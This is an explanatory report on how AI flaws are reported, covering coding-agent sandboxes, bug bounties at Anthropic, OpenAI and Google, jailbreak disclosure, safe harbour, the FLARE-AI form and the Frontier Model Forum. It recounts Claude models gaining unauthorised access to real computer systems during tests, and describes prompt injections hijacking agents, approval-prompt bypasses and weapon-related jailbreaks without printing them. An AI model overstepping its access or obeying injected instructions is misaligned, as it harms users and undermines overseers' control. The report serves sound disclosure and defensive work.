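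A mandatory sandbox isn't feasible yet because too many computers can't run one. It would probably be feasible to require that an agent always run with approval prompts or a sandbox, unless it is already inside a container or virtual machine that does the same job. Google's `--yolo` is close to this. Anthropic already checks for a recognised sandbox when a user with full administrator rights tries to skip the prompts, and it could extend the check to everyone. Users whose computers can't run a sandbox would keep the prompts, and the others would lose only the most dangerous option, running with neither.

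Some products also need tighter sandboxes. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read the files where developers commonly keep cloud passwords, and Gemini CLI's default sandbox on macOS leaves the network open. A hijacked agent with both kinds of access could steal those passwords without leaving the sandbox. A sandbox alone would not have prevented the problem in OpenAI's repository, because the file carrying the attacker's instructions was in a folder where the agent was supposed to write. Makers also have to prevent each new run from trusting files that an earlier run could have changed.

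## How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google take in reports about their own systems

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could patch their coding agents because Elad Meged had a way to report his findings to them. All three companies pay outsiders to report flaws in their software, but these programmes exclude ordinary jailbreaks. Someone who finds a dangerous jailbreak may therefore struggle to report it, even though they could report a faulty login page in minutes.

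### What the security programmes pay for

Anthropic runs its public bug bounty on HackerOne, a platform that hosts such programmes for many companies. Under its May 2026 rules, the bounty covers flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code. Researchers must supply a working proof of concept, and Anthropic promises to acknowledge each report within three business days.

Some rules depend on how Claude Code is set up. If a user turns on a mode that lets the agent edit files without asking, and another program then runs an edited file, Anthropic holds the user responsible. This is reasonable when the user chose the mode. But Claude Code now starts in auto mode, which also lets the agent edit the project without asking, so a user may not have chosen to allow those edits.

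Anthropic also warns that it will probably close reports of new ways to bypass Claude Code's approval prompt as duplicates, because it is working on a broader fix. Meged recommended that kind of fix, but a researcher who finds another bypass in the meantime may earn nothing.

OpenAI (2025) also aims to acknowledge reports within three business days. It raised its rewards in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). A critical flaw in ChatGPT, Codex or the OpenAI API can earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000 before bonuses. In an example from OpenAI, cited in Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over an account with one click would rise from $6,500 to $51,577.

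OpenAI pays more for a reliable proof of concept, which helps its engineers isolate the bug. It also plans bonus pools for people who test newly launched features. Anthropic, by contrast, treats flaws in preview and beta features as "non-core" for their first month. OpenAI's approach seems better for users, since new features have had the least testing.

Such a programme worked well in September 2026. Rai's *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* describes how researchers at the start-up Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to find a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's community forum. The flaw gave them access to an employee's ChatGPT account and to OpenAI's private code. They proved this by submitting a proposed change, but did not look through sensitive information. They reported the flaw, and OpenAI fixed it.

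### Hijacked agents and the 50% rule

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bug bounty for problems that could harm people but may not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. It covers prompt injections that hijack somebody else's agent and ways to evade account bans. OpenAI's staff can move reports between the safety and security programmes, so a researcher who picks the wrong one shouldn't have to start again. The top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

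A prompt injection qualifies only if it works at least half the time, which makes reports quick to check. An attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once when staff try it five times, but one that works one time in ten has only a 41% chance.

Attackers don't need that much reliability. If 1,000 people's agents read a web page with a hidden instruction that works one time in ten, the attacker hijacks about 100 agents. OpenAI could test each reported attack 50 times instead of five, which would reveal a one-in-ten attack more than 99% of the time. Staff could automate the attempts, so a lower threshold seems practical.

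### When researchers may publish

Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until they have its written confirmation. It sets no deadline for giving that confirmation. OpenAI asks researchers to keep quiet until it has a fix or a sufficient mitigation, and then agrees a publication date with them. A slow repair therefore delays publication at both companies, whereas Google's Project Zero counts its 90 days from when it files a report.

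Google has gone further by publishing some reports itself. Under the policy in its *Expanding Transparency*, Google will automatically publish reports submitted from 1 December 2026 that earn $10,000 or more. It will publish them at least 30 days after the fix and at least seven days after paying and notifying the researcher. Researchers can remain anonymous and propose edits. Google leaves out special events and grants that may involve unreleased products.

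Google wants researchers, and the AI agents they now use, to learn from good reports. It receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and the average report is three times as long. Published reports may help people avoid reporting flaws that somebody has already found, although many duplicates probably concern flaws that Google hasn't fixed yet.

Google counts the time to automatic publication from the date of the fix, so the rule never applies to a flaw that stays unfixed. But the company asks outside researchers only for reasonable notice before they publish on their own, so they can still put pressure on it. The automatic rule is a stronger commitment to openness than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, because nobody has to remember to ask for a valuable report to be published anymore.

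### What 264 AI vendors accept

Most AI companies have much less detailed rules. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, studied 264 companies that the research firm Gartner lists as sellers of AI products. They searched company websites, bug bounty platforms and the wider web for disclosure policies, and found them for 168 companies. The other 96, or 36%, had no channel for reports, not even an email address for security problems.

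Only 48 of the companies mentioned AI in their policies. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each by topic. To check the method, two of them separately labelled the same 100 passages and mostly agreed.

Whether a policy accepted a report depended heavily on the type of problem. Nine of the ten policies that mentioned model extraction, which means copying a model by querying it, accepted reports of it. Ten of 14 (71%) accepted reports of prompt injection, ten of 22 (45%) accepted reports of harmful or insecure output, and three of 11 (27%) accepted reports of jailbreaks. For hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, the paper gives both 17% and 14%, but its counts (one policy out of seven) support 14%.

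The 27% is a share of only the policies that mention jailbreaks. The three companies that accept them make up about 1% of the whole sample. Because so few policies mention jailbreaks, one more company accepting them would raise the 27% to 33%.

Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three groups:

- **Proactive** (46 companies): They say how they handle AI problems. Nine actively encourage reports, 29 add AI to their general rules, and eight send AI problems to a separate address or form.
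- **Silent** (115 companies): They have a channel but don't mention AI in their policies. Some accept AI reports anyway. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has fixed a prompt injection flaw although its policy doesn't mention AI.
- **Restrictive** (103 companies): Seven refuse AI reports, and the other 96 are the companies with no channel at all.

The name of the last group is misleading, since most of its members give researchers no contact for reports. The study covers companies' written policies, not how they handle reports. Small firms that add a ready-made chatbot to an existing product are mostly missing from Gartner's lists, and the study's preliminary look suggests that they have not yet adopted AI disclosure rules.

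The largest developers have begun accepting reports of more kinds of AI problem since the study's data ended in August 2025. OpenAI had argued that model security issues were unsuited to bug bounties because it could not fix them directly, but it now pays for reports of reliable prompt injections. Anthropic has opened a public channel for reporting jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all still exclude jailbreaks in general from their main programmes.

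### A jailbreak found by an outsider

Suppose a chemistry student who has never joined a bounty programme finds a wording that gets several chatbots to explain how to make a chemical weapon. The table shows the main routes that the three companies offered for reporting jailbreaks in 2026. It draws on Anthropic's bounty rules, *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) and *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026); OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) and its later update; and Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026).

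| Route | Who can use it | Reward | Rules on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: email address for jailbreaks | Anyone | None stated | None stated |
| Anthropic: form for universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Anyone | None stated | None stated |
| Anthropic: HackerOne channel for cyber jailbreaks in its model Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Allowed once the researcher and Anthropic agree on timing |
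| Anthropic: biological bounty | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI: biological bounty | Accepted applicants | Up to $50,000 | A confidentiality agreement covers all prompts and findings |
| Google: feedback buttons in its products | Any user | None | None stated |

None of these routes fits the student's discovery well. Anthropic's form and both bounties concern biology, so she would have to ask the chatbots for dangerous biological information to find out whether her method qualifies. Her only other option is to email Anthropic, but its bounty rules of May 2026 and its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) give different addresses. Anthropic's three-day promise appears to cover only security reports, so she may not get a reply.

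She could apply to OpenAI's biological bounty and wait. With Google, she could give the answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe. Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the training programme MATS, and Gleave, who leads the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, tried this. They got no acknowledgement, and the feedback form had no place to describe a method rather than a single bad answer.

Barton-Cooper was in a similar position to the student. In October 2025 he emailed SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, about a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on many kinds of harmful request. He included redacted screenshots of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

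Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that people outside the bounty programs have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak that gets a model to help with weapons. That is too strong for biological jailbreaks of Anthropic's models, which anyone can report through the form. It seems right for most other cases, because a reporting channel is of little use if nobody has to answer reports or act on them.

### What confidentiality agreements cover

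Anthropic and OpenAI require people who join their biological bounties to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's terms, they can't reveal any jailbreak without permission, "even resolved ones". They also can't reveal the test questions or details of the filters. In return, Anthropic gives accepted participants free access to a copy of the model and authorises them to test on it.

Some secrecy is justified because anyone can copy a published jailbreak, and the test questions could show a reader which information is most useful for a biological weapon. But the agreements also prevent participants from disclosing facts that would not help someone build a weapon, including that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was and how long the company took to respond.

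Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has questioned why anybody would sign such an agreement to tell an organisation what is wrong with it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement that would keep prompts and harmful outputs secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected developers. This would protect the public just as well as current agreements do, and outsiders could see whether companies act on the reports.

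### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is

Participants in either bounty also depend on the company's judgement of their jailbreaks. Anthropic awards money on a sliding scale, using an internal grading rubric and its "sole criteria and discretion". A company that has advertised its safeguards has a reason to give low grades, and a researcher who hasn't seen the rubric can't tell whether it did.

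Anthropic has published a draft scale, developed with partners, for rating jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. It adds up scores for how much a jailbreak helps an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can find it. The total gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Staff can raise the level if they think the scores understate the risk, but they can't lower it.

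The same behaviour can get different grades at different times. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak would score 0.

Anthropic published the scale after a dispute over a report about Fable 5. The report reached the White House, and the US government suspended access to the model within days of its launch in June 2026. Anthropic tested the reported technique and found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. According to an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes, Fable refused to review deliberately insecure code for security issues but agreed to fix it. Moussouris, whom Anthropic had asked to assess the report without pay, called this "the model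 working as intended".

Anthropic's evidence is convincing because anyone with access to the other models can repeat the comparison. But the company stood to lose a great deal from a high grade. A public scale lets outsiders check a company's reasoning when it has such a stake in the result, and Anthropic and OpenAI could publish something similar for biology. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest giving enough detail for an expert to tell whether a jailbreak qualifies, and allowing appeals to an independent expert. Neither would require publishing the questions or answers.

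### Publishing a jailbreak that nobody can fully fix

If a company ignores the student, she could post her method online. This might force a quick response, but anyone could copy the method before the company acts. Anthropic's severity scale reflects this danger by scoring how easily attackers can find a technique. One that a trusted reporter keeps secret can score 0, while a public one gets the full score, so posting a jailbreak raises its severity.

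An ordinary software vulnerability becomes much less dangerous once users install a fix, but there may be no such point for a jailbreak. Suppose a new filter cuts the student's success rate from 90% to 5%. Someone who tries 20 times still has a 64% chance of at least one success, assuming that the attempts are independent and the company doesn't close the account first. If the student can't publish until the jailbreak is fixed, she may never be able to publish.

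A set period works better, provided she can't publish everything when it ends. After 90 days, for example, she could publish the type of jailbreak, its severity, the date she reported it and how far the success rate had fallen. She would hold back the prompts for as long as they worked. This would show readers how well the company had responded without telling attackers much.

### Why companies keep jailbreaks separate

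The companies mainly argue that a bug bounty suits problems that engineers can fix one at a time. In the policies that Piao and colleagues collected, Google says that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. Meta mentions problems that nobody can reproduce consistently. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google considers disclosure programmes the wrong solution because the fixes take long-term work across several disciplines.

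Google is right that most jailbreaks, such as tricking a chatbot into swearing, harm nobody. But "the user's own session" is a poor test for jailbreaks involving weapons, since the victims would be other people. OpenAI seems to recognize this difference, because it offers $50,000 for a universal biological jailbreak, more than its base reward for an ordinary critical vulnerability.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. They also cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. This finding partly supports the companies, because removing one jailbreak from a model with hundreds achieves little. But if the same simple techniques worked less well on the other two models, developers can make progress, and reports would show them where to start.

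The number of reports is a more practical obstacle. AI makes bad reports easy to write, and the open-source project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 after receiving a large number of unreliable ones, according to Clubic. Paying for every jailbreak would probably attract even more. Developers can therefore justify limiting rewards to serious cases, but they should still answer serious reports. An open form that required the type of harm and proof that the method works on several requests would filter out most of the less serious ones.

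Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that companies fear liability, because a record of a known danger could help someone sue them later. This could explain SpaceXAI's silence, but the company could also have too few staff handling reports. Both work for organisations that test models or train people who do, so they would benefit from better programmes. Their proposals mostly follow practices that software companies accepted long ago.

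### Testers who come by invitation

Companies also invite outside organisations to test models before release. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had "paused external safety testing". The claim is misleading about both the scope and the date.

After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It paused no other outside tests, but it briefly paused its own cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. The outside evaluations were also paused for several weeks, and Reuters reported on 31 August that they had resumed. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that this pause affected the public bounty.

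Under stricter rules, the testers who run these evaluations must now by default use a sandbox with no internet access, check that it is sealed before each evaluation, and monitor the model while it works. These rules address the cause of the July incidents, a testing environment that had internet access by mistake.

eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* concerns a separate matter. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did not receive the model Mythos 5.1 before its release, although the British government said the two were still working together. Invited testers can see things that the public can't, but their access depends on the company's consent each time.

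### What a safe harbour can promise

A researcher also needs to know whether testing could get her into trouble. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK's Computer Misuse Act both punish unauthorised access to computers, so permission from a system's owner is important. Jailbreak researchers can also break a company's terms of service by testing a safeguard, because usage policies forbid requests for harmful output.

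In January 2026 HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research, described in Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it. The company also grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports the researcher if someone else brings a claim over authorised work.

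Anthropic's own promise is narrower. It will not take legal action against researchers who follow its policy in good faith, but it decides "in our sole determination" whether they did, and it doesn't promise to leave their accounts open. Since the programme excludes jailbreaks, the student can't be sure that the promise covers her. The field for the new AI safe harbour was also empty in HackerOne's entry for the programme in May 2026. By contrast, a July 2024 copy of OpenAI's rules extended its safe harbour to research on model behaviour, even though OpenAI didn't pay for that research.

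A company's permission to test its systems binds only that company. Prosecutors can still bring charges, although the permission would make their case harder. Other firms can object if the test touches their systems, as it might when an agent connects to an outside calendar or payment service. OpenAI's safety bounty requires people who test such connections to comply with the other firms' terms.

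Only a change in the law can remove the remaining legal risk to researchers. *Policy Pulse* describes a proposed amendment to a British cybersecurity bill that would require the government to report on whether good-faith researchers need a legal defence under the Computer Misuse Act. By early September 2026, the committee examining the bill had not reached the amendment. In the United States, researchers have an exemption from the law against bypassing digital locks, but must seek its renewal every three years.

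HackerOne's safe harbour applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If the student tries her wording on five companies' chatbots, she needs safe harbour from each company and has to send each one a separate report.

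## One flaw in many models: the FLARE-AI reporting system

In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that reporting one flaw separately to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Many people will stop after the first report, and the company that receives it rarely tells its rivals.

In 2025 Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, and 33 co-authors proposed a shared system for reporting such flaws. In July 2026 a smaller group that included Longpre released a working demonstration called FLARE-AI, short for Flaw Reporting for AI.

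### Why one flaw affects several companies

Rival models often share weaknesses because their developers use similar training data or designs, as Ruth Appel of Stanford explains in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025). In mid-2026, several AI web browsers, including OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, shared a flaw that let a company called LayerX bypass their safeguards by convincing the model that it was playing a game. A browser fooled in this way might try to hack a website, according to Knight's *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (2026). LayerX says the companies have fixed the problem.

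Many products also run on the same model. A bank's chatbot and a hospital's booking assistant may both use one developer's model, and a customer who finds a flaw in the chatbot has no reason to think of the hospital. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny of the university's Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC, says that someone who spots a problem in one system isn't checking whether other vendors have the same weakness.

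### The 2025 proposal

The 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* grew out of a 2024 workshop on outside testing of AI systems. Its contributors came from 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and HackerOne. Longpre and Appel summarise its main recommendations in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

Researchers would all use the same form, which would cover the system, the time, the flaw, how to reproduce it and which policy it violates. If the flaw is in a model's output, they would also state how often the bad output appears, because a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same prompt.

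Companies would give researchers a safe harbour and pay for reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws. Finally, a new Disclosure Coordination Center would do for AI flaws roughly what CERT/CC does for software vulnerabilities. It would receive reports and pass them to everyone who might need to act, such as model developers, hosting sites, app makers and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, it would also set the publication date and handle companies' requests for more time.

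FLARE-AI provides the standard form and part of the routing. It can't provide legal protection, which only companies and legislators can grant, and it doesn't negotiate publication dates.

### What 12 reporting systems ask for

Before building FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 prominent systems for reporting AI problems. Four belong to AI developers, and the others to security bodies, international organisations and groups that collect records of AI failures. The table gives some results of the comparison.

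| System | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports | Process for sharing reports | Route to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google (AI bounty) | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI (content reports) | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No | No |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | 4 | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
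| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Yes | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No | Yes | No |
| AI Vulnerability Database | 6 | 13–19 | No | No | Yes |
| Mozilla 0DIN | 9 | 10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes | No | Yes |
| AIAAIC | 9 | 10 | No | No | Yes |
| OECD | 7 | 29 | No | Yes | Yes |

Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. Nine have a route to public disclosure, and eight have a process for coordinating with other organisations. The total number of fields ranges from seven on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on MITRE's.

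The eight coordinating systems include programmes at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which makes the companies look more cooperative than they probably are. Longpre and colleagues counted a system as coordinating if its operators had processes for sharing reports with others, such as governments or affected companies. They found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors in practice.

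From the survey and from conversations with researchers, they identified five design problems:

- Reporting channels are hard to find. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted reports, and fewer had heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC.
- It is often unclear which problems a channel accepts, and organisations classify them in incompatible ways. Google, for example, divides prompt attacks into four categories but accepts only three in its bounty.
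- Forms often omit details that engineers need. A user may reach Claude through Anthropic's website, its API or another company's product, and each may behave differently, but most forms ask only for the model's name. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the flaw is already public, which affects how urgent the repair is.
- Organisations don't share reports widely, and those that do have no common format that other organisations' software can read.
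- Few systems give guidance on evidence that is illegal to possess, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A researcher who attaches it to a report may commit a crime.

The survey is slightly out of date because the researchers examined the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, before OpenAI opened its safety bounty and Anthropic opened its channel for cyber jailbreaks. The number of fields on a form is also a rough guide to effort, because describing a flaw in full can take longer than filling in ten drop-down menus.

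### What the experts wanted changed

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues showed early versions of FLARE-AI to 49 experts from 32 organisations. Nine worked for AI developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The rest included academics, vulnerability coordinators and staff of bug bounty platforms.

People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted a lot of detail. The designers compromised with a few required questions and many optional ones, most of which appear only when an earlier answer makes them relevant. They also made contact details optional and added an "unknown" answer for people who can't tell which model they used. The form separates harm to an individual from harm to society because the two can differ. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users may do little damage to each of them but a lot across millions.

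The consultation let developers say what they could use, which should make them more likely to accept the reports. However, it was not an independent review, since 12 of the 14 academics came from the five universities where FLARE-AI's contributors work. Most of the organisations were in North America and Europe.

### One jailbreak, step by step

Suppose the chemistry student who found the jailbreak tries her wording 20 times on each of five chatbots. It works 18 times on the first, 11 on the second, 3 on the third and never on the other two. She opens FLARE-AI's website and answers three yes-or-no questions.

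The first two questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it. She answers no and yes, so FLARE-AI classifies her report as a vulnerability. If nobody could misuse the flaw, it would be a hazard. If the flaw had already caused harm, the report would be a security incident or a real-world incident, depending on whether someone could misuse the flaw.

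The third question is whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. It doesn't, so she continues. If it did, FLARE-AI would stop the report and direct her to the appropriate authorities.

She then fills in six required fields: an identifier for herself, the systems affected, the type of flaw, a description of the flaw, the kinds of harm it could cause, and the time. The form has up to 30 fields, and she uses some of the optional ones to give her success rates, the steps to reproduce the jailbreak and her plans for publishing it. The form also displays the companies' usage policies so that she can point out which rules the chatbots' answers break.

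FLARE-AI turns her answers into a file in JSON-LD, a text format that labels each piece of information, such as the model's name or the flaw's severity, so that software can read it. A company's software could use these labels to send the report to the right team. FLARE-AI can also convert reports into the formats that CERT/CC and others already use.

The labels are only as accurate as what people enter. The paper's sample report lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, but according to its description, the reporter extracted part of two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. Software that relied on the label would file the report under the wrong model.

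At the last step, the student can download the file and choose who receives it. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the systems she named, so it would suggest the developers of the first three chatbots. She should add the developers of the other two, because her wording may also work on those chatbots. If it worked one time in ten, she would still have a 12% chance of seeing no success in 20 attempts.

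She should also remove any public database from the list, because her description could help someone repeat the attack. FLARE-AI's designers plan to send only public information to such databases and give the technical details to developers, but a cautious reporter would not rely on that plan during a demonstration.

By default, FLARE-AI does not store reports on a central server. A user can create the file and send it herself, so only she and the recipients will have copies. This protects people worried about retaliation and leaves hackers no central collection of unfixed flaws to steal.

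### Who receives the reports

When FLARE-AI opened on 1 July 2026, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. According to Zhu and colleagues, if a reporter chose any other recipient, the system only added it to a list that the reporter could download with the report. The student might therefore still have to contact most of the five developers herself, but she would only have to write the report once.

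CERT/CC, one of the organisations connected to FLARE-AI, receives reports through VINCE, its platform for coordinating disclosure. Its staff review the report and, if they think it warranted, contact the affected developers and the companies that build products on their models. They can also assign CVE numbers and publish notes about the flaw. This arrangement is the closest thing so far to the Disclosure Coordination Center, because people with long experience of such cases decide whom to tell and when.

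CERT/CC can help most with flaws in code, because CVE records don't suit jailbreaks well. But it can also warn several developers about a jailbreak at once.

Companies' own rules can also prevent researchers from warning other developers about a shared flaw. The confidentiality agreements for Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological bounties would stop participants from sending a jailbreak to a competitor. Read literally, Anthropic's request for secrecy in its public bounty also rules out a private warning to Google, and a researcher who gave one might lose the safe harbour. Companies could solve this by stating in their rules that researchers may privately inform other affected developers and coordinators such as CERT/CC.

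### Does it work?

Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads people to report more flaws or companies to fix them faster, and Longpre and colleagues leave this for future research. Their evidence so far comes from sessions in which security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. The participants pointed out confusing terms and missing options, which the designers then fixed. This suggests that the form is usable for security researchers, but most people who find flaws in chatbots are not security researchers.

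A better test would follow the same shared flaws through both routes. The researchers could count how many affected developers confirm receiving each report, and how many days pass before the last developer has reduced the problem. Counting reports alone would be misleading, because a form that makes reporting easier also encourages careless reports.

Apple limited how many bug reports researchers could submit after receiving a flood of poor AI-written ones, according to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*. The Italian start-up Bynario then found a serious flaw in macOS and couldn't report it because of the limit. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Knight that managing large numbers of minor reports would be a serious challenge for systems like FLARE-AI.

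Sending each report to many recipients multiplies the time spent checking worthless ones. At 15 minutes each, 100 worthless reports take one company 25 hours to check, or 300 hours in total if each goes to 12 organisations. Companies can use the labelled fields to put reports with clear steps and success rates first, though someone using AI to write a false report can invent those too. Security researchers suggested software that recognises near-identical reports, but FLARE-AI doesn't keep old reports to compare with new ones. Each recipient would have to compare reports separately, or CERT/CC could do it for everyone.

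### The risk of leaks

Wider distribution also makes leaks more likely. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking a report before the repair, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five recipients and 26% with 30. A leaked jailbreak could be used immediately against every chatbot it works on.

Telling only one company isn't safe either, because the other companies' users stay exposed to anyone who finds the same jailbreak. The student should therefore send the full details only to organisations that can fix the problem or coordinate the repair. Everyone else can wait for a summary without the prompts.

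Many flaws don't need this caution. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, distinguishes between security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws in its disclosure policy. It generally gives developers advance notice of a vulnerability if most people would consider it undesirable, attackers could soon use it to cause real harm, and a specific technical fix is feasible. Most behavioural flaws fall outside this group, but Transluce includes universal jailbreaks and those related to serious cyber or biological threats.

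This is a good rule for FLARE-AI's users, except that private notice should not depend on whether a fix is feasible. A dangerous jailbreak is even more harmful to publish when nobody can fix it. By contrast, publishing the finding that a chatbot gives women worse career advice poses little risk and may prompt the developer to act.

### Who makes companies act

Companies can ignore a FLARE-AI report as easily as an emailed one. Several organisations have committed to integrating FLARE-AI with their systems, but receiving a report doesn't oblige them to fix anything. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, who co-led the project, told Knight that without coordinated disclosure there are "no external mechanisms to enforce transparency".

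FLARE-AI doesn't yet provide such a mechanism, partly because it keeps no reports. Outsiders can't look up which flaws a company has received or how long it took to respond. Stanford HAI described the coordination centre proposed in 2025 as a public clearinghouse of known flaws and developers' efforts to address them, which would put more pressure on companies.

The designers could provide some of that pressure without building a store of dangerous prompts. If the reporter agreed, FLARE-AI could keep only the date, the type of flaw, the companies notified and whether each had replied, then publish these entries after a set period. The list would reveal little to attackers but would show which companies had never replied.

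A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), would give the idea official backing. Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced it on 18 June 2026, after some of FLARE-AI's developers advised on it. A revised draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), would have NIST run a voluntary reporting programme and either set up a national database of AI flaws or adapt an existing one. NIST could let a university or research institution run the database. The draft defines a flaw in almost the same words as the FLARE-AI paper.

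The Office of Congresswoman Deborah Ross compares the plan to NIST's National Vulnerability Database, which organisations around the world use to track software vulnerabilities. Such a database would address Chowdhury's other concern, that reporting systems need credible and authoritative organisations behind them. But the draft doesn't require developers to report flaws, fix them or tell their competitors about them.

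The bill may not pass soon. None of the 11 AI bills that the House Science Committee approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Other organisations are also building reporting systems. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation presented SAFE, a global platform for sharing AI incidents and near misses (Antipov, 2026, *Linux Foundation представила SAFE*). If SAFE and FLARE-AI can exchange reports, a person who files with one will reach users of both. Otherwise reporters will have another form to fill in. The largest AI developers can also warn each other privately through the Frontier Model Forum, which the student can't join.

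## Sharing threats and lessons between competing developers: the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit through which six large AI developers can privately warn each other about jailbreaks and other dangers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Under an agreement from March 2025, a member that learns of a flaw in several companies' models can tell the other members, so the person who reported it may not have to contact each company separately. Outsiders can see very little of how members use the agreement.

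### Who belongs to the Forum

The Frontier Model Forum's staff collect good safety practices, support research and help developers, governments and academics share information, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). They concentrate on severe dangers such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. To join, a company must be able to develop or deploy the most advanced models at scale, have a record of safety work and intend to contribute. An executive from each member sits on the board. The organisation is small, with operating revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year.

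The Forum's entry rules exclude most companies that build products on other developers' models. SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers aren't members either, although a jailbreak that works on a member's model may also work on theirs.

### From Anthropic's proposal to an agreement

In 2023 Anthropic proposed a way for developers to tell each other about significant risks and how to reduce them. Anthropic modeled the proposal on coordinated vulnerability disclosure and was already testing the idea with other developers, according to its *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*. It also promised to share what it learned about the process with governments.

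The members' 2025 agreement is narrower than Anthropic's plan in some ways. Anthropic wanted each risk to come with a fix. Members have shared some fixes, but the agreement has no category specifically for them. Anthropic also hoped that deployers, such as a bank with a chatbot, would use the information to check their own systems, but the Forum passes information only to members. Neither plan includes publication, the last step of coordinated disclosure for software.

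Members can share three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

- **Vulnerabilities:** weaknesses that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the material a model learns from.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who the attackers are and the technical signs that give them away.
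- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks.

Despite its name, the first category includes flaws in a model's behaviour.

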